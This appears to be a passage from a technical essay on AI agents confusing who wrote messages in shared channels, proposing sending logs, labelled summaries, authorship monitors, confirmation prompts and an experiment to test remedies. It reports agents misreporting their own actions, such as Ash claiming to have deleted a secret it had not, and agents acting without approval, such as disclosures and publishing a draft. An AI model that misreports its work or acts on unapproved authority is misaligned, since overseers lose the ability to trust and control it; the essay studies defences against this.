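Putting an agent's own posts in the assistant role gives them the label the model learned in training for its own messages. When Luo and Laban relabelled each conversation from the agent's point of view, human reviewers found no role confusion in the sample they checked. If the original turn is still in the context, the harness can replace the returned copy with a short note, such as "Message 501 appeared in the channel." The note confirms delivery without repeating the message.

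Microsoft's Agent Framework similarly switches the other agents' replies from the assistant role to the user role for each participant, and later switches them back. GitHub user ltwlf reported in the issue *Agent AuthorName not preserved during group chat role-switching* that this sometimes lost the author's name or replaced it with a different agent's. The fault depended on timing and was more likely with five or more agents. Live events still showed the right names, so a developer watching the conversation could easily have missed the wrong ones in the saved history.

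A reply that carries the wrong name can also stall a group chat. Govaerdhanan (2025), answering a question on Microsoft's support forum, explains that the chat's manager uses the role and author name to identify which agent has just spoken.

Many models also don't recognise messages in the assistant role as their own, and models tend to overlook mistakes there. Moving a mistake to another role can help a model notice it, but Chen and colleagues call this a diagnostic tool, not a robust defence.

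The harness also has to verify that the agent wrote the post, because placing a twin's message in the assistant role would cause the other-as-self error.

Current systems differ in what they do with an agent's own post and in how well they can distinguish two instances:

| System | The agent's own post | Two instances |
|---|---|---|
| Slack's Bolt | Drops the event by default | Indistinguishable if they share an app account |
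| OpenClaw on Discord | Filters it as a trigger, though bot posts can stay visible | Sessions share one bot account |
| Microsoft's Agent Framework | Sends it only to the other agents | Distinguished by agent name |
| Claude Code sessions | Rejects messages to the session's own name | Distinguished by reply address or short identifier |

### Keeping authors in summaries and memory

Compaction can undo these safeguards by turning labelled messages into unlabelled prose. A summary should name the author of every offer, decision and approval, preferably with message IDs. For example, "There was an offer to delete the old backups" could become "Birch (instance 1, message 501) offered to delete the old backups, and Dana (message 503) approved."

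The harness should copy the names and IDs into the summary from its own records, because the model writing the summary may already be wrong about who wrote what. The harness can also check that every ID in the summary exists and belongs to the person or instance named. Names and IDs make summaries longer, so they should probably be included only for statements that someone might act on.

Memory files need the same treatment, especially if several instances write to them. The experiments with stored credentials suggest that naming the owner in the text helps. But labels can't help if the harness loads the wrong agent's file, which HoffDesk suspected had happened in its compaction bug.

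### A record of everything the agent sends

The harness can identify many returned messages without relying on the model. It needs a log of every message that any instance sends, with the message ID, the instance ID and a hash of the text. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small change to the text gives a different code.

```text
to send a text to a channel:
    entry = log.add(instance = MY_ID, channel, hash(text))
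    entry.message_id = post(text, channel)

to label an incoming message m:
    if m.account is known and is not one of OUR_ACCOUNTS:
        return "sent by someone else"

    entry = log.find(m.message_id)
    if there is no entry:
        entry = log.find(m.channel, hash(m.text))
    if there is no entry:
        return "sender unknown"

    if entry.instance == MY_ID:
        return "sent by you"
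    return "sent by another instance of you"
```

The program stores the hash before it posts the message because the platform may deliver the message back before the harness has recorded its ID. The hash also helps identify copies that arrive without an ID.

Suppose that Birch really does have two instances on account 9038, and that Dana uses account 4471. Three messages reach instance 1:

| Message | Account and ID | Entry in the log | Label |
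|---|---|---|---|
| "Backup finished at 02:10. Shall I delete the old copies?" | 9038, message 501 | Instance 1 | Sent by you |
| "I'll check the disk first." | 9038, message 502 | Instance 2 | Sent by another instance of you |
| "You wrote: Shall I delete the old copies? Go ahead." | 4471, message 503 | None | Sent by someone else |

Instance 1 can now tell that it made the offer, that a real twin is checking the disk, and that Dana has approved the deletion. An account filter would have hidden the twin's message.

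The label on Dana's message is correct, but the message contains a sentence Birch wrote. The hash can't reveal this, because Dana quoted only half of the original post and added other words. On many platforms, a reply includes a link to the original message, which the harness could use to label the quotation separately.

An edited copy is harder to identify. Suppose a tool returns the line "Backup finished 02:10, delete old copies?" from a status page, without an account or message ID. The wording has changed, so the hash no longer matches and the program returns "sender unknown". If the program had only the other three labels, it would probably have to label the line as someone else's, and the harness, rather than Birch, would make the self-as-other error.

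Comparing the words loosely would catch this edit but would also match similar, unrelated posts. Exact matches can also be wrong. If Birch once wrote "Done", the harness would label any unattributed "Done" from the same channel "sent by you". The harness should therefore rely on a hash alone only for longer texts, or for a few seconds after sending.

The log also has to contain each message as it was posted to the channel. OpenClaw can split one turn into several messages, and a hash of the whole turn would match none of them. The harness also shouldn't delete entries too soon, because an agent may read a channel's history weeks later, and a post without an entry would look like one the agent never sent. Nylas recommends keeping the IDs of processed messages for 24 to 48 hours, which is long enough to catch duplicate deliveries but too short for this purpose.

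*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes a related approach, which traces a phrase in an agent's answer back to its sources. A program scores how much each earlier turn contributed to the phrase. If a high-scoring turn is one of the agent's own, the program repeats the process for that turn, until it reaches text from the user or the system. If the turn is a tool result, the program goes back to the agent's request for it. In one example, an agent promises an airline customer a full refund from travel insurance. A single round of scoring points to the notice that the booking was cancelled, which doesn't mention insurance. Repeated scoring leads back to the customer's health problem and the insurance record.

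Across four models, repeated scoring found 82% to 94% of the original sources, compared with 11% to 38% for a single round. Other models supplied most of the reference answers, though people checked samples. The method requires only the recorded conversation, so an operator can use it with a closed model.

However, it treats every user message as an outside source. If Birch's guess that the disk is full came back in the user role, the trace would stop there and the guess would look like independent evidence. If Birch fetched the post with a tool, the trace would lead to the fetch request, not to the turn in which Birch made the guess. The harness would first have to use the log to link each returned message to its original turn.

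### Finding errors that get through

The same log can reveal mistakes after they happen. A program can search an agent's messages and any visible reasoning for claims about authorship, such as "as Dana suggested" or "you approved this", and check them against the log and the channel. It can also require the agent to give a message ID for any approval it relies on. Dwyer's agent couldn't have supplied one, because no message from the user contained the go-ahead. These checks don't help when an agent acts on a mistaken belief without stating it.

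Talk of twins or forks is easier to find. A search for phrases such as "another instance of me", "the other Flux" or "forked from" would have flagged the Flux case within minutes. But it would miss an agent that credits its own idea to a human colleague. It would also wrongly flag agents that really do have twins, and the message Claude Code sent itself through the browser while only pretending to be another instance.

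False alarms can easily outnumber real errors. Suppose that one step in 10,000 contains the error, and that a monitor catches 90% of the errors but also flags 1% of the other steps. The share of alarms that are real is then

P = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009

or about one in 112. A person would soon stop reading such alarms, so a program should first check each one against the sending log. If the log shows a second instance that wrote the message, the agent was right and nobody needs to look.

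Another agent can also notice the error, as Ash did. It needs an instruction to report the error, ideally to the operator as well as in the channel. It also needs access to the log, because otherwise it can't distinguish two sessions that share an account. Running an observer on every conversation roughly doubles the text models have to read, so it makes more sense to call one only after an alarm.

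Asking the agent itself takes less effort but is much less reliable. Its answer comes from the same context that misled it, and asking doesn't restore a record that the harness has dropped. The question can also introduce the idea of a twin. In Xu's experiment, models asked about an inserted memory reported one almost as often when it was a copy of their own memory as when it wasn't.

Agents can also be wrong about their own recent actions. Shapira and colleagues report that the agent Ash claimed to have deleted a secret someone had emailed it, when it had only wiped its local mail setup. Ash's owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. An agent's statement that it did or didn't write a post therefore needs to be checked against the log.

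### Confirming before serious actions

Whatever causes the error, the harness can limit the damage by asking a person for approval before the agent does something hard to undo, such as deleting data, publishing files, deploying software or sending private information. An approval prompt could have stopped both Flux's disclosure and the publication of Dwyer's draft, but Flux had no such check and Dwyer had turned the prompts off.

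When an agent asks for confirmation, the answer must come from someone with the authority to give it, through a channel the agent can't write to. Ash asked twice before it reset its email, but the non-owner who wanted the secret deleted gave both approvals, and the owner had to reinstall the mail server. If Birch asked for confirmation in a channel where its own posts come back unlabelled, it could mistake one of them for the answer. Collecting the answer through a button or a separate prompt avoids this.

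Messages between Claude Code sessions never count as the user's consent, and Anthropic adds a further safeguard. By default, a session that runs without prompts holds incoming messages for the user's approval and drops them after five minutes if nobody responds. But it accepts messages directly if the sending session identifies itself as also running without prompts. Two unattended sessions can therefore still give each other work, and a person is least likely to notice a mistake about authorship in that case.

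People approve confirmation prompts without reading them when there are too many, so the list of actions that require confirmation should be short. The prompt should also show the message that the agent is treating as permission, with its author and ID. A user who is asked only to confirm a deletion might agree out of habit, but would probably notice if the prompt showed that the agent had written the approval itself.

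### A test of the remedies

To compare these measures, researchers could add two more writers, an agent on a different model and a person, to the proposed experiment with an agent and its real twin. The posts should be similar in length and content, and the test would vary three things:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Label | None; display name; account ID; account ID plus the agent's own ID in its instructions; label from the sending log; assistant role |
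| Route | Channel event; result of a history tool; summary |
| Time since sending | Next step; 50 messages later; after the original turn has left the context |

Delay here means how much has happened in the context since a message was sent, because a model has no other way to tell how long ago it sent one. The assistant role makes sense only for a channel event, while the other five labels work with all three routes. This gives 5 × 3 + 1 = 16 combinations of label and route, or 48 with the three delays. Four writers bring the total to 192 conditions, and 100 runs of each would take 19,200 runs per model.

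As before, the researchers would first watch the agent do something that depends on who wrote the post, such as doing a job that the writer had promised to do, and question it only afterwards. They could reuse Li and colleagues' question, adding "another copy of you", "another agent" and "can't tell" as options and varying the order of the answers so that no letter has an advantage. This needs only the model's answers, so it would also work on closed models. A separate question about the post's content would show whether the agent had read it properly.

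The results should include at least these rates for every condition:

- The self-as-other rate is the share of the agent's own posts that it attributes to anyone else.
- The imaginary-twin rate is the share of its own posts that it attributes to another copy of itself.
- The other-as-self rate is the share of other writers' posts that it claims, with the twin's posts counted separately.
- The harmful-action rate is the share of runs in which the agent discloses something, acts without approval or abandons its own job because of the mistake.

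Overall accuracy wouldn't be enough, because it would reward an agent for always denying authorship. The researchers should also report how often the agent answers "can't tell", because a remedy could reduce every error rate just by making the agent unwilling to answer.

With 100 runs per condition, the test could show that a label cuts the error rate from 40% to 20%, but it couldn't detect a reduction from 2% to 1%. A condition with no observed errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%. To detect rarer errors, operators would have to compare sending logs with agents' behaviour over many ordinary conversations.
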